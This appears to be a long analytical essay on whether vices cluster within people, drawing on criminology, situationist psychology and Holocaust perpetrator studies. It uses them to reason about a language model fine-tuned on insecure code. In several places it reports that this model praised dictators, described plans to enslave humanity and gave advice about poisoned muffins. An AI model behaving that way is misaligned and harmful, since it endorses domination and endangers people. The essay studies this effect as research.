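Heiler and colleagues counted a cluster as specialised if the ratio was at least 16. Sexual, corrupt and computer crimes met that threshold, but economic crime did not. Economic crime could not have met it, because it makes up 16% of the total, which limits its ratio to about six (100% divided by 16%). Yet fraudsters seem to repeat their crimes more than almost any other offenders. Part of that repetition may come from single schemes that led to several charges, which the data do not separate from repeated offending.

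Computer crime is the nearest human counterpart to writing insecure code on purpose. It is so rare that these offenders' next charge is usually for something else, even though the ratio of 194 makes them look like extreme specialists.

*Sex offenders: specialists, generalists - or both?* (Soothill, Francis and colleagues, 2000) raises the possibility in its title that sex offenders are specialists in one sense and generalists in another. For example, a man may steal and fight as well as commit sexual offences, but always choose the same kind of victim. Police records miss most people who do serious harm only in an official role, such as a camp guard who is law-abiding at home.

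### Why records are mixed

Low self-control is the explanation closest to a bundle of traits. In Osgood and Schreck's sample of seniors, each extra point on a five-point scale of liking danger and risk raised the odds of committing each offence by about 21%. But a single trait can't explain why some offenders persistently lean towards violence, and the seniors who liked risk leaned slightly towards non-violent offences. The theory could also become circular if a person's crimes are the main evidence of their low self-control.

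Opportunity explains some differences in the crimes people commit better than character does. Nobody can take bribes without a job that gives them influence worth paying for, and an official with a good salary has little reason to steal cars. A warehouse worker who loses his job can no longer steal from the stockroom and may start shoplifting instead. His record would then include more kinds of crime, even though his character hasn't changed.

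Arrest practice could distort records in either direction. As Piquero and colleagues point out, police are quicker to suspect people they have arrested before. A known burglar's record will become more varied if they suspect him of every local crime, and more uniform if they suspect him only of burglaries. Court records are also incomplete. In a long study of boys in Pittsburgh, up to 70% of those who committed serious violence had no conviction for it. But arrest practice is unlikely to be the main reason for versatility, since 13 of the studies in Klein's review that failed to support specialisation relied on self-reports.

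A criminal record can itself lead to new kinds of crime. A man convicted of assault may lose his job and his wife, fail to find new work, and start selling drugs. Criminologists call this state dependence, meaning that past crime changes a person's situation in ways that make further crime more likely. Piquero and colleagues conclude that both this process and stable differences between people matter. For example, several studies found that men committed fewer crimes when they were married, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in the men's underlying tendency to offend.

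Only the first of these explanations involves entangled dispositions. Opportunity, policing and a ruined reputation can all give someone a varied criminal record without making them more dishonest or cruel. The correlation of .60 or more between violence and other offences is therefore probably higher than the correlation between the underlying dispositions, although state dependence should matter less for 12-year-olds than for adults.

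### Vices that are not crimes

Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory and Jessor's syndrome both extend beyond crime, but mostly to drinking, drug use, recklessness and trouble at school. There is good evidence that these behaviours and crime tend to occur in the same people, and twin studies suggest that part of the link is genetic. Wayne Osgood and colleagues found in 1988 that a general tendency accounted for almost all of the correlation among crime, heavy drinking, drug use and dangerous driving. But each behaviour also had stable causes of its own, which were about as important as the general tendency.

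Criminologists seldom measure envy, cowardice or disloyalty to friends, so none of this research shows that thieves also have these traits. Lawbreaking is also too common to be a reliable sign of bad character. By age 40, nearly all the London men had admitted to some offence, and about 40% had a conviction.

Most repeat offenders seem to share impatience and a taste for risk, rather than a wish to do harm. If a language model had learned this pattern from accurate records, training it to commit one crime should make it generally reckless and unreliable. The model trained on insecure code instead praised dictators and described plans to enslave humanity. This is closer to deliberate, ideological malice, which plays little part in ordinary burglars' crimes.

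## Do people act consistently from one situation to another?

Criminal records show what people did in situations they mostly got themselves into, so a varied record may only reflect varied opportunities. Psychologists can instead put many people into the same situations and compare what they do. When they tested honesty and kindness this way, people acted much less consistently than those words imply. Some psychologists concluded that situations explain behaviour better than broad, stable character traits do, a view called situationism.

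### Honesty tests on schoolchildren

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would find out. In one test, the children marked their own papers without knowing that the researchers had already recorded their answers. *Vindicating virtue* (Croom, 2014) reports that the project included 33 behavioural tests of honesty, altruism and self-control, and 10,865 children aged 8 to 16 from 23 communities. The tests covered classrooms, homes, play and athletics.

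Hartshorne and May concluded in 1928 that honesty is "a function of the situation" rather than something inside the child. The average correlation between one test of children's honesty and another was only about .20. With a correlation that low, only about 56% of the children who were more honest than average on one test would also be more honest than average on the next. If honesty were one broad trait, the children who cheated in class should mostly have been the ones who cheated at sports.

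That conclusion was a little too strong, since a correlation of .20 is not zero. When Roger Burton reanalysed the more reliable tests in 1963, he found a modest general tendency towards honesty. Hartshorne and May's study still provides some of the best evidence on the subject, because they watched the same children in many situations, which few later researchers have had the resources to do.

### The .30 ceiling

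Cross-situational consistency is the correlation between people's behaviour in one situation and their behaviour in another. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed forty years of attempts to find it, along with attempts to predict behaviour from personality questionnaires. The correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour was seldom above about .30, and critics of trait psychology came to treat this figure as an upper limit. Scores on the dark-trait questionnaires correlated even more weakly with spiteful choices in a money game.

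*The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, summarises Mischel's position as the claim that behaviour is too inconsistent for global traits to describe people accurately. Many psychologists read Mischel's book as denying that people differ at all, and he complained in 1973 that they had misunderstood it. Decades later, he wrote that researchers had been looking for the coherence of personality in the wrong places. They had assumed it would appear as a stable ranking, with the most conscientious child in one setting also the most conscientious in the next.

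### Obedience, hurry and a coin

Situationists also rely on experiments in which a change of circumstances had a large effect on how people treated others.

In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies of the early 1960s, an experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage in steps to 450. The man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, he screamed and demanded to be let out at 270 volts. 80% of participants still went at least that far and 65% went to 450, though they didn't seem to enjoy it. In another version, two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and participants stopped there or one step later.

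John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a talk, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in an alley, coughing and groaning. The analysis covered 40 students in three small groups. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% (one of ten) of those told they were late.

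Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972) left a dime in the coin return of a shopping-mall payphone for some callers but not for others. As each caller walked away, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had not. Blevins and Murphy (1974) and Weyant and Clark (1977) repeated the experiment and found no reliable effect. Other experiments do suggest that a good mood makes people more helpful, so the general idea may be right, but the famous 1972 figures deserve little weight.

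In these three experiments, the researchers observed each person in only one condition, so they could not measure anyone's consistency. That limitation matters more here than the experiments' size. Suppose hurry makes every seminarian less likely to stop and help, but the students most likely to stop when they have time are still the most likely to stop when they are late. The ranking of the students would then be perfectly consistent, even though the rate of helping fell from 63% to 10%. The experiments can still show that most people's kindness gives way under fairly light pressure.

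Such results still leave room for personality. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the effects in several classic experiments, including Milgram's and the seminary study, into correlations. These were roughly .40, not much above the supposed ceiling for traits.

### Harman and Doris against global traits

Around the turn of the century, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris turned this evidence against virtue ethics, the tradition descended from Aristotle that puts good character at the centre of morality. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

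1. Virtue ethics depends on global traits, such as an honesty that shows itself at work, at home, in exams and in card games.
2. If most people had global traits, they would act consistently across situations that call for the same trait, even when some of those situations make it difficult.
3. Careful observation shows that most people do not.
4. Most people therefore have, at most, local traits, such as honesty in one kind of setting.

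In *Lack of Character*, Doris (2002) concluded that "people typically lack character," though he allowed that a few might be truly virtuous or truly vicious. Harman went further and suggested that there may be no such thing as character.

In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of the same book, Doris says the second step requires only that a person with a trait show it with a probability markedly above chance. He adds that some of the situations must be hard enough that not everyone would show the trait. For example, being talkative at a party where everyone is talkative is little evidence of extraversion.

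Local traits, which are tied to particular situations, can be very narrow. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, imagines a person who reliably helps pick up dropped papers after finding a dime in a payphone's coin return but walks past when it is empty. On this view, our friends seem consistent largely because we usually see them in the same few situations. For example, someone may always be patient at the office because their job is undemanding.

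Doris's account of local traits is weakest in its use of the word "situation". The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Doris never says how narrow a local trait should be. A man might be honest at work, or only about money at work, or only about money when no promotion is at stake. Doris also counts being among friends as a kind of situation, so lasting kindness to friends becomes a local trait. But friends, like strangers, can ask for help when one is late or in a bad mood. Kindness to friends that persists in those conditions is already a fairly broad trait.

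The reviewer also objects that Doris doesn't distinguish trivial circumstances from serious ones. Rates of helping Jews during the Holocaust differed between countries, but a non-Jew who helped faced death in Poland and not in Denmark, and a decent person can reasonably give weight to that risk. The challenge to the idea of stable character comes from the effects of trivial circumstances, such as being a few minutes late.

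### Do the experiments measure virtue?

Most defenders of Aristotle reply that virtue is rare, as he believed. If so, virtue can still be an ideal, but it doesn't help predict what ordinary people do. Other replies challenge the evidence.

In *Errors about errors* (2002), Gopal Sreenivasan accepts the data but denies that the experiments adequately test character. He argues that the experimenters ignore differences between how they and the participants see the situation, count behaviour only marginally connected with the trait, and overlook that a virtue is a disposition to respond as one *should*. This reply is strongest against Hartshorne and May. A child who pockets a stray coin may believe that finding it makes it theirs, and one who lies to protect a friend may think that loyalty requires it. The reply is much weaker against Milgram, because a man screaming to be let out obviously calls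 for compassion.

Rachana Kamtekar argues that situationists have the wrong idea of consistency. For an Aristotelian, a person acts consistently if their conduct makes sense given their own values and plans. A girl who bluffs in games but won't copy in an exam may look inconsistent to an observer with a checklist of honest behaviors, but her conduct makes sense to her because she thinks bluffing is part of any game and copying is wrong.

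That may well be true of her, but it doesn't help anyone else predict her behaviour. A teacher who knows only that she never copies in exams still has little idea what she will do on the sports field. The reply can also be given too easily, since almost any behaviour fits *some* set of values. Doris warns that a theory of personality would be untestable if no behaviour could count against it.

Perhaps other motives outweighed people's compassion. Milgram's participants may have valued obedience, or trusted the experimenter to know what he was doing. Embarrassment could be another such motive. In a 1969 experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think that fear of looking foolish explains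 results like this, and that people underestimate its strength. If they are right, what people feel and want still explains their conduct, but kindness that gives way to mild embarrassment is not what people usually mean by a virtue.

People seem somewhat more helpful outside the laboratory. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and Britain, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. On average, though, fewer than four of about 16 bystanders intervened, so a victim could not count on any particular bystander to help.

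### One act and twenty

Seymour Epstein had a different answer to Mischel. He argued that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as a single question makes a poor exam, because too much depends on luck, mood and the details of the situation or question. An average over many acts should measure the trait better. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* describes how Epstein showed in 1979 that, for several kinds of response, reliability rises as researchers average over more occasions.

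The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If any two acts correlate at r, the averages of two separate sets of k acts will correlate at

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = .20 and k = 20, this is 4/4.8, or about .83. The peculiarities of each occasion largely cancel out, leaving mostly the person's general tendency. The correlation of .20 for honesty is therefore compatible with large and lasting differences between people in their average honesty.

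A single act is still hard to predict. The average of 20 acts correlates with one further act at only √(.20 × .83), or .41. Among people with above-average honesty over the first 20 acts, about 81% would be above average over the next 20, but only 63% on the next act alone.

The formula also assumes that all the acts are equally related, whereas acts in the same setting usually have more in common. Suppose that any two acts in the same setting correlate at .40, but an act in the classroom and an act at home correlate at .20. The average of 20 classroom acts will then correlate with the average of 20 acts at home at .47, and adding more acts from these two settings cannot raise this above .50. Mischel and Philip Peake reported a similar pattern in college students' conscientiousness in 1982. Averaging made behaviour within each setting look much more stable, but the correlations between settings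 stayed low. Epstein's reply works best when the observations come from many different situations.

Whether a person's average behavior or a single act matters depends on how much harm one lapse could do. A manager who wants a punctual receptionist can rely on the average, because one late morning does little harm. A bank deciding who may transfer its reserves has to worry about the single act, because one theft could ruin it, even by an employee with years of honest work.

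A high average for honesty makes a lapse less likely. If scores are bell-shaped, someone whose average over 20 acts is two standard deviations above the mean has about a 0.35% chance that their next act will be among the most dishonest 5% of all acts. That is still three or four such acts in every 1,000, so a bank would be wise to require a second signature even from an employee with this record.

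### Patterns within the inconsistency

Mischel later looked for patterns in how each person's behaviour varied between situations. With Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, he studied children at a summer treatment camp, recording how each child behaved in situations such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. They described each child by a set of if–then rules. For example, one boy might lash out when other children tease him but obey adults, while another ignores teasing but lashes out when an adult tells him off. The two could have the same average level of aggression, and a researcher who correlated behaviour across the two situations would find no consistency, yet anyone who knew the boys could predict which of them would lash out in each situation.

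People differ in which situations seem alike to them. Someone who hears criticism in a colleague's remark and in a joke at the bowling alley may react defensively to both, although an observer would class one as work and the other as leisure. Some apparent inconsistency may therefore come from sorting situations by place and activity instead of by what they mean to the people in them.

If–then profiles do not show that people have the traditional virtues. A stable profile can be as narrow as one of Doris's local traits, and it can contain a rule such as "if nobody is checking, then cheat". The psychologist John Johnson also complained that the theory behind the profiles only relabels beliefs, desires and abilities that everyone already knew about. But the labels matter less than the practical advice to record what triggers a behaviour as well as how often it occurs.

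In research published in 2001, William Fleeson asked students to report several times a day, over two weeks or more, how talkative, hard-working or friendly they were being at the time. Most students covered nearly the whole range, so the quiet ones were sometimes quite outgoing, but each student's average hardly changed from one part of the study to another. Fleeson treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. An extravert's distribution sits higher than other people's but overlaps with theirs considerably. His figures come from self-reports about everyday conduct, so they may not carry over to rare and serious wrongs, where a person's extremes matter more than their average.

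Christian Miller proposes that most people do have global traits, but that these are neither virtues nor vices. Miller (2023) treats virtue and vice as threshold concepts. To count as honest, for example, a person must reliably refrain from cheating. Nobody can be both honest and dishonest, but some people may meet neither standard. Miller thinks most of us have mixed traits, made up of some good dispositions and some bad ones. A student might want to think of herself as honest but also want a better mark, so she cheats a little when it is safe and stops before it becomes too obvious to ignore.

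Mixed traits fit the experiments better than virtue or vice, because they allow for people who help readily in one condition and walk past in another. But almost any record of good and bad conduct would fit some mixture, so the theory is informative only if it specifies the particular dispositions, such as the student's wish to think well of herself, and predicts when each will determine what a person does.

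### One trait or several?

Being inconsistent in one virtue is different from having one virtue without another. A woman who tells the truth at work but lies at home is inconsistent in honesty. If a man is truthful and unkind in every situation, he is consistent in both traits but has honesty without kindness.

Doris denies that people show broad traits consistently, and that good traits tend to come with other good traits and bad with bad. He acknowledges that either claim could be true without the other, and the experiments test almost only the first. He and Harman concentrated on compassion, and nobody checked whether the seminarians who stopped for the man in the alley were also more truthful. Real perpetrators provide better evidence about traits that conflict within a single setting than experiments on whether people help pick up dropped papers.

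Inconsistency makes links between traits harder to see. Suppose that honest acts correlate with one another at .20, as do kind acts, and that the underlying traits of honesty and kindness correlate at .60. One honest act will then correlate with one kind act at only .60 × .20, or .12, so a researcher who compared single acts could easily miss how strongly the traits are linked. The average of 20 honest acts will correlate with the average of 20 kind acts at .50.

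Doris reviews evidence that people commonly expect others to behave far more consistently across situations than they actually do, and attribute others' behavior to personal qualities when circumstances would explain it better. This tendency seems to be stronger in Western countries than in East Asia.

This matters for what a language model would infer from insecure code. The 6,000 training examples are a very large sample of conduct, but they all come from one kind of situation. Given how people actually behave, they are strong evidence of a local trait and much weaker evidence of how the coder would treat a spouse. Someone who believed in global traits would expect a treacherous coder to be treacherous everywhere. The fine-tuned model's advice about poisoned muffins fits that expectation better, although the model behaved inconsistently from one prompt to the next.

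## How can people commit serious harm and stay decent elsewhere?

The children in Hartshorne and May's tests cheated in some settings and not in others, but the stakes were small. During the Holocaust, men with no record of violence shot unarmed people at close range for months, and many then returned to their families and respectable jobs. If vices clustered tightly, these men should have stood out for other bad conduct before and after the killings.

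### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The best-known case is a unit of about 500 policemen from Hamburg. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs the unit's first massacre from the records of two judicial investigations, which questioned 210 former members in the 1960s and early 1970s. Most of the unit's men had been civilians whom the army considered too old for the front. Their average age was 39, and more than 60% were working class, many of them dockers and truck drivers. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, but all had grown up before it took power. Hardly any had seen combat.

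On 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp told his battalion that they had to round up the 1,800 Jews of the Polish village of Józefów, send the young men to a work camp and shoot everyone else. He had tears in his eyes. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and a captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others followed. By dusk the battalion had shot about 1,500 people, mostly women, children and the elderly.

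More men got out of the shooting as the day went on. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty, some hung around the trucks looking busy, and some started shooting but could not continue. In *Ordinary Men*, first published in 1992, Browning (2024) estimates that perhaps 10% of the men, and certainly no more than 20%, did not kill. Fear of punishment does not explain why the rest did. In hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians led to the dire punishment that defendants said was inevitable. One man in the battalion who refused got extra guard duty and no promotion. A lieutenant who refused the night before the massacre, and openly said he disapproved, went back to Hamburg a few months later and rose in rank.

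Most of those who refused to kill said they were too weak to do it, rather than claiming they were too good. This avoided a quarrel with their comrades, but it also let the others see killing as a sign of strength.

The men who had shot all day at Józefów found later killings easier. They drank heavily and avoided talking about the first massacre. Browning distinguishes three groups in the months that followed. A core of increasingly enthusiastic killers volunteered for firing squads. A larger group killed when assigned to but did not seek it out, and some of them let people escape when nobody was watching. A small group refused or evaded the killing. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Why Did 'Ordinary' Germans Kill Jews?*, the battalion killed 38,000 Jews and deported another 45,000 to the death camp at Treblinka.

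When at least 80% of the men in a unit kill, the killing reveals little about what any one of them was like beforehand. As an invented example, suppose that half the men are kind in ordinary life, and that 80% of the kind ones and 90% of the others will shoot. Learning that a man shot lowers the chance that he was kind from 50% to only 47%, while learning that he refused raises it to 67%. A terrible act can therefore be weaker evidence about character than a small one that few people commit. This example does not cover what killing does to a man afterwards.

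### Did the killers think it was wrong?

Daniel Goldhagen read many of the same interrogations and came to a different view of the men. In *A reply to my critics* (1996), he argues that the killers believed exterminating the Jews was necessary and just. If they did, there is no need to explain how decent men came to act against their consciences, because they thought they were doing right.

Goldhagen set out his evidence at a symposium with Browning, published as *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). One member of the battalion testified that so many men volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind. Another described photographs of the killings hanging on a wall, where anyone could order copies. Obedience cannot account for Goldhagen's strongest example, which comes from a different group, the guards on a death march from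 the Helmbrechts camp at the end of the war. On the second day, one of Himmler's adjutants ordered them to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. Over the next three weeks they killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march, and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them.

Browning replied that Goldhagen had excluded any uncorroborated testimony that made a killer look better, which left him mainly with admissions of eagerness. One policeman told investigators that he remembered only a few minor deportations. Two days later he returned uninvited and described how, at Józefów, he had missed his fourth victim on purpose, run into the woods and vomited. Goldhagen's method excludes this account, though the policeman seems unlikely to have made it up, since he came back voluntarily and incriminated himself by telling it.

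Browning also pointed to 14 young men from Luxembourg who served in the battalion but had not grown up in Germany. A German witness said that, after Józefów, they took part in every action their company carried out. He is only one witness, but two of the Luxembourgers later wrote about their service and listed every act of defiance they could remember. Neither mentioned Jews, and they would probably have said so if they had refused to shoot.

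Browning has the better case on the battalion. Goldhagen writes that none of the men mentioned peer pressure, whereas Browning cites one who said he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward. But Browning's account of reluctant men worn down by conformity doesn't fit the guards at Helmbrechts, who chose their victims by group and against orders. The philosopher Zangwill, in *Perpetrator Motivation*, thinks both views are quite plausible.

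Goldhagen and Browning disagree mainly about these men's motives, and neither thinks they were generally cruel people who had found an outlet. Goldhagen thinks their cruelty depended on a belief about one group of victims, while Browning thinks it depended largely on the situation. On either account, a man could be brutal to Jews in Poland without being brutal to his neighbours in Hamburg.

### Doubling

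The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied SS doctors at Auschwitz, whose profession should have made killing especially hard. They carried out "selections", deciding which arriving prisoners would go to the gas chambers and which would work. In *The Nazi Doctors*, Lifton (1986) proposed that they managed this by doubling, the division of the self into two functioning wholes. In his account, an "Auschwitz self" did the killing, while the earlier self survived and let the doctor go on thinking of himself as a "humane physician, husband, father".

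Doubling differs from multiple personality, in which the separate selves tend either not to know about each other or to regard each other as alien. A doctor knew that he made selections, but Lifton argues that he disowned their meaning because he did not regard a selection as murder. It helped that the doctors went on leave every other month or so, spending a few days with their wives and children, usually in Germany, and kept the two worlds apart. One doctor, Ernst B., told Lifton that he could never have let his wife visit the camp.

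Lifton's evidence is rich, but doubling describes the behavior more than it explains it. The main evidence that a man had two selves is that he behaved in two ways, which is what needs explaining. The cases also vary a great deal. *The Psychology of Genocide*, a part of the same book, describes the doubling of the chief doctor, Eduard Wirths, as strong and conflicted, whereas Josef Mengele's earlier self was easily absorbed into his Auschwitz self, so he may have had little to keep separate.

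Some perpetrators also acted decently inside the camp. Olga Lengyel, a prisoner doctor, called the SS doctor Fritz Klein one of the zealots of the extermination. She also reported that he brought medicine for her patients, protected her from cruel guards, and was the only German in Auschwitz who never shouted. Her account is better evidence of mixed conduct than anything the doctors said about themselves, since she had no reason to flatter him.

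### Eight ways to excuse an act

The psychologist Albert Bandura offered an explanation that does not need a second self. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, argues that moral standards restrain people only when something activates them, and that people have many ways of keeping them switched off. A man can therefore keep his standards, apply them at home, and feel no guilt about breaking them at work. The theory lists eight mechanisms, which *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) groups by whether they alter how someone sees the act, their own part in it, its effects or its victims. Policemen and their records provide examples of most of them:

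- Moral justification: Trapp told his men to remember that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany.
- Euphemistic language: German documents called the murder of scattered Jewish communities "clearing the flatlands".
- Advantageous comparison: in a questionnaire item quoted in *Psychosocial Correlates of Reactive and Proactive Aggression among Protesters*, damaging property is no big deal when other people are beating people up.
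- Displacement of responsibility: Trapp said that orders were orders.
- Diffusion of responsibility: men who had surrounded a ghetto said that they were only in the cordon.
- Distorting the consequences: one man reasoned that the Jews would not have escaped even if he had stepped out.
- Blaming the victim: a man from a police battalion had believed that the Jews caused Germany's decline after the First World War.
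- Dehumanisation: another said that he and his comrades did not acknowledge Jews as human beings.

Most of these remarks date from decades after the war, when the men were talking to prosecutors. They could be excuses the men came up with later, rather than thoughts that made the killing possible. Experiments help because researchers can supply the excuse before the harm. In 1975 Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson let students set the strength of what they believed were electric shocks. The students chose stronger shocks when they had overheard an assistant call the recipients an animalistic, rotten bunch. They also chose stronger shocks when they thought several people's settings would be averaged, so that nobody was individually responsible.

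*Confirmatory factor analysis of the Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement Scale* reports correlations of .43 to .71 between the eight mechanisms, with an average of .56, among young people in trouble with the law. Those who accept one excuse therefore tend to accept the others. In *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions*, Concha-Salgado, Ramírez and colleagues (2022) describe this general tendency as a key predictor of delinquency and aggression. It was also among the traits most closely tied to the dark factor, so readiness to make excuses belongs with the dark traits. But people who have little talent for inventing excuses can still adopt those supplied by a comrade, a commander or a government.

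### Thoughtlessness and loyalty

Hannah Arendt reported on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she described him as thoughtless rather than monstrous or fanatical. She meant that he spoke in clichés and seemed unable to look at anything from another person's point of view. On her account, people can do evil without wicked motives, so a man could do great harm at his desk and still be a considerate neighbour.

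Historians have since undermined Arendt's portrait of Eichmann, though not necessarily her idea about thoughtlessness. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* draws on interviews Eichmann gave in Argentina in the 1950s to Willem Sassen, a Dutch former SS man. Among sympathisers, Eichmann was proud of his work and regretted that he had not killed more Jews. On trial for his life, he was at least partly performing the role of a dull official. Arendt could answer that a fanatic may also be unable to imagine other people's lives. Even so, thoughtlessness better explains a man who schedules trains than the policemen at Józefów, who shot people face to face and got blood on their uniforms.

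The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people do harm when they identify with a leader and a cause and believe that what they are doing is worthwhile. They call this engaged followership, and they reject the idea that such people obey without thinking. Milgram's participants often carried on when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, but tended to refuse when he told them they had no choice, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were obeying blindly.

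Committed followership explains volunteers and ideologues well. It fits Józefów less neatly, because Trapp hated the order and never presented it as a noble task. Loyalty may still have mattered. The men called him "Papa Trapp", and Browning wonders whether they were unwilling to let down a popular officer. A man who stepped out also left his share of the killing to his friends. In that setting, loyalty and consideration for comrades, which are usually virtues, made a man more likely to kill.

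### How complete was the separation?

Some of these men seem to have kept their two lives separate permanently. Kurt Heissmeyer infected 20 Jewish children with tuberculosis at the Neuengamme concentration camp and then had them murdered so that they could not testify. Lifton notes that after the war Heissmeyer was a highly regarded lung specialist in Magdeburg. Many members of Battalion 101 stayed in the police.

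A good reputation is weak evidence of a good private life. Wives and children seldom testified, and few people in the 1940s and 1950s reported violence at home. The killers' own accounts are even weaker evidence. Lifton interviewed 28 former Nazi doctors, five of whom had worked in death camps, according to the Los Angeles Times review of his book *The Nazi Doctors*. He saw that the interviews attracted them partly because they could meet him as a fellow doctor and have their decency confirmed. The policemen also had a legal reason to hide any zeal, since admitting it could have sent them to prison.

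Within the battalion, the harm seems to have spread, at least to similar acts. Brutalization is the process by which violence makes a person readier for more of it. Browning concludes that the killing brutalized the men, rather than that they killed because they were already brutalized, since they had seen no fighting beforehand. Lieutenant Gnade, for example, once hurried his men back from Minsk to keep them out of a killing, but later came to enjoy killing. The violence also spread to new victims. One evening in January 1943, some of the men were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów, where only the oldest inhabitants had stayed behind, and killed 12 to 15 of them, mostly women. During the killing they learned that the policeman was only wounded, but they finished, burned down the village and then went to the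 cinema.

Even so, the men kept some ordinary decencies. Captain Wohlauf brought his pregnant bride to watch the clearing of a ghetto, and some of his men were indignant that he had exposed a pregnant woman to such a sight. They did not extend that concern to the pregnant women they were forcing onto the trains.

It is harder to establish whether men who commit this kind of violence go on to be violent at home. In a large American study from the 1980s, Vietnam veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder were considerably more likely than other veterans to have been violent towards a partner. Most of those men had fought in a war but had not murdered civilians, and their violence may have come from fear, anger and sleeplessness rather than a loss of moral scruple. In this way, one kind of harm can lead to another even if the vices themselves are not linked.

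### What the killer thinks he is doing

In a speech to SS leaders at Posen in October 1943, Heinrich Himmler argued that killing under orders left a man's character sound but that stealing from the dead would corrupt it. He told the men that they had seen hundreds of corpses lying together and had remained decent, and that this had made them hard. He also warned that anyone who took even a watch or a cigarette from the dead for himself would be punished without mercy.

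This is morally grotesque, and Himmler did not apply it consistently, since he kept Odilo Globocnik in charge of the killing around Lublin despite a record of corruption. But it may be partly right as psychology. A man who believes that his act is a duty does not have to conclude that he is a murderer, so he has no new self-image to act on elsewhere. A man who steals for himself knows that he is a thief, and once he accepts that, he may find the next dishonest act easier. The same act could therefore change two people differently, depending on what each thinks he is doing. Similarly, training on insecure code did little damage to a model when the users in the prompts requested the code for teaching.

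The evidence for the first half of this claim is reasonably good. Authorization seems to have protected the killers' opinion of themselves and perhaps their conduct at home, though they still became more brutal on duty. Battalion 101 provides little evidence for the second half, because the men who continued to see the killing as plainly wrong were the most likely to stop. Some did carry on with an uneasy conscience. A Jewish man who passed as a Pole and worked as an interpreter for German police in the town of Mir thought that most of them considered killing Jews dirty and preferred not to discuss it. Three of the 13 policemen never took part, and nobody recorded how the other ten treated their families.

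## Do differences between people show how one person changes?

Historians know how Lieutenant Gnade of Battalion 101 changed because witnesses described him both before and after he came to enjoy killing. Psychologists who study trait bundles usually measure many people once and check whether, say, the more callous ones are also vainer. Fine-tuning changes a single model, so a correlation across many people can be a poor guide to the result and can even have the wrong sign.

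### Fast typists and hurried typists

The standard example comes from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker, and Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, retell it. Experienced typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so faster typists make fewer mistakes. But any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. These invented figures, in errors per 100 words, have that pattern:

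| Typist | Typing slowly | At usual speed | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9 errors at 20 words a minute | 10 at 30 | 11 at 40 |
| Office worker | 6 at 40 | 7 at 50 | 8 at 60 |
| Professional | 3 at 60 | 4 at 70 | 5 at 80 |

The three typists' average speeds are 30, 50 and 70, and their average errors are 10, 7 and 4, so the correlation between the averages is −1. Within each typist, the correlation between speed and errors is +1, though real typists would be less regular. A researcher who tested many typists like these once each, at whatever speed they happened to type, would find a correlation of about −.71. Testing each typist once mixes the two patterns, and in this case the differences between typists outweigh the effect of hurrying.

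An employer who knew only the −.71 correlation might tell staff to type faster to reduce mistakes, but they would make more. Some typists are both fast and accurate because they have experience, which they don't gain by being told to hurry. Statisticians call this mistaken inference from groups to individuals the ecological fallacy.

Virtues could behave the same way. Suppose a good upbringing makes people both honest and tactful, so the two traits correlate across people. A dinner guest who decides to be more honest than usual one evening may still have to be less tactful.

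### Molenaar's two conditions

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar set out when the two kinds of correlation have to agree. He borrowed the idea of ergodicity from the physics of heat. In an ergodic gas, following one molecule for a very long time gives the same statistics as observing all the molecules at one instant. For people, this means that between-person structure (how traits correlate across a population) is the same as within-person structure (how they vary together over time in one person). Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, explain the two conditions it requires:

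- Stationarity: a person's averages, variances and correlations stay the same over time. Their mood can go up and down, but the pattern of ups and downs can't change. A student who gets less frustrated as she learns calculus breaks this condition.
- Homogeneity: everyone has the same averages, variances and correlations as everyone else.

Homogeneity requires people to have the same averages, as well as to respond in the same way. Hamaker and Schuurman imagine a researcher who finds that a drink reduces anxiety by the same amount in every person he studies. He then surveys a large group on one evening and finds that the people who drank more are more anxious, because people who usually drink more are also usually more anxious. The typists also fail to meet the condition, because their averages differ even though each of them makes one extra error when typing ten words a minute faster.

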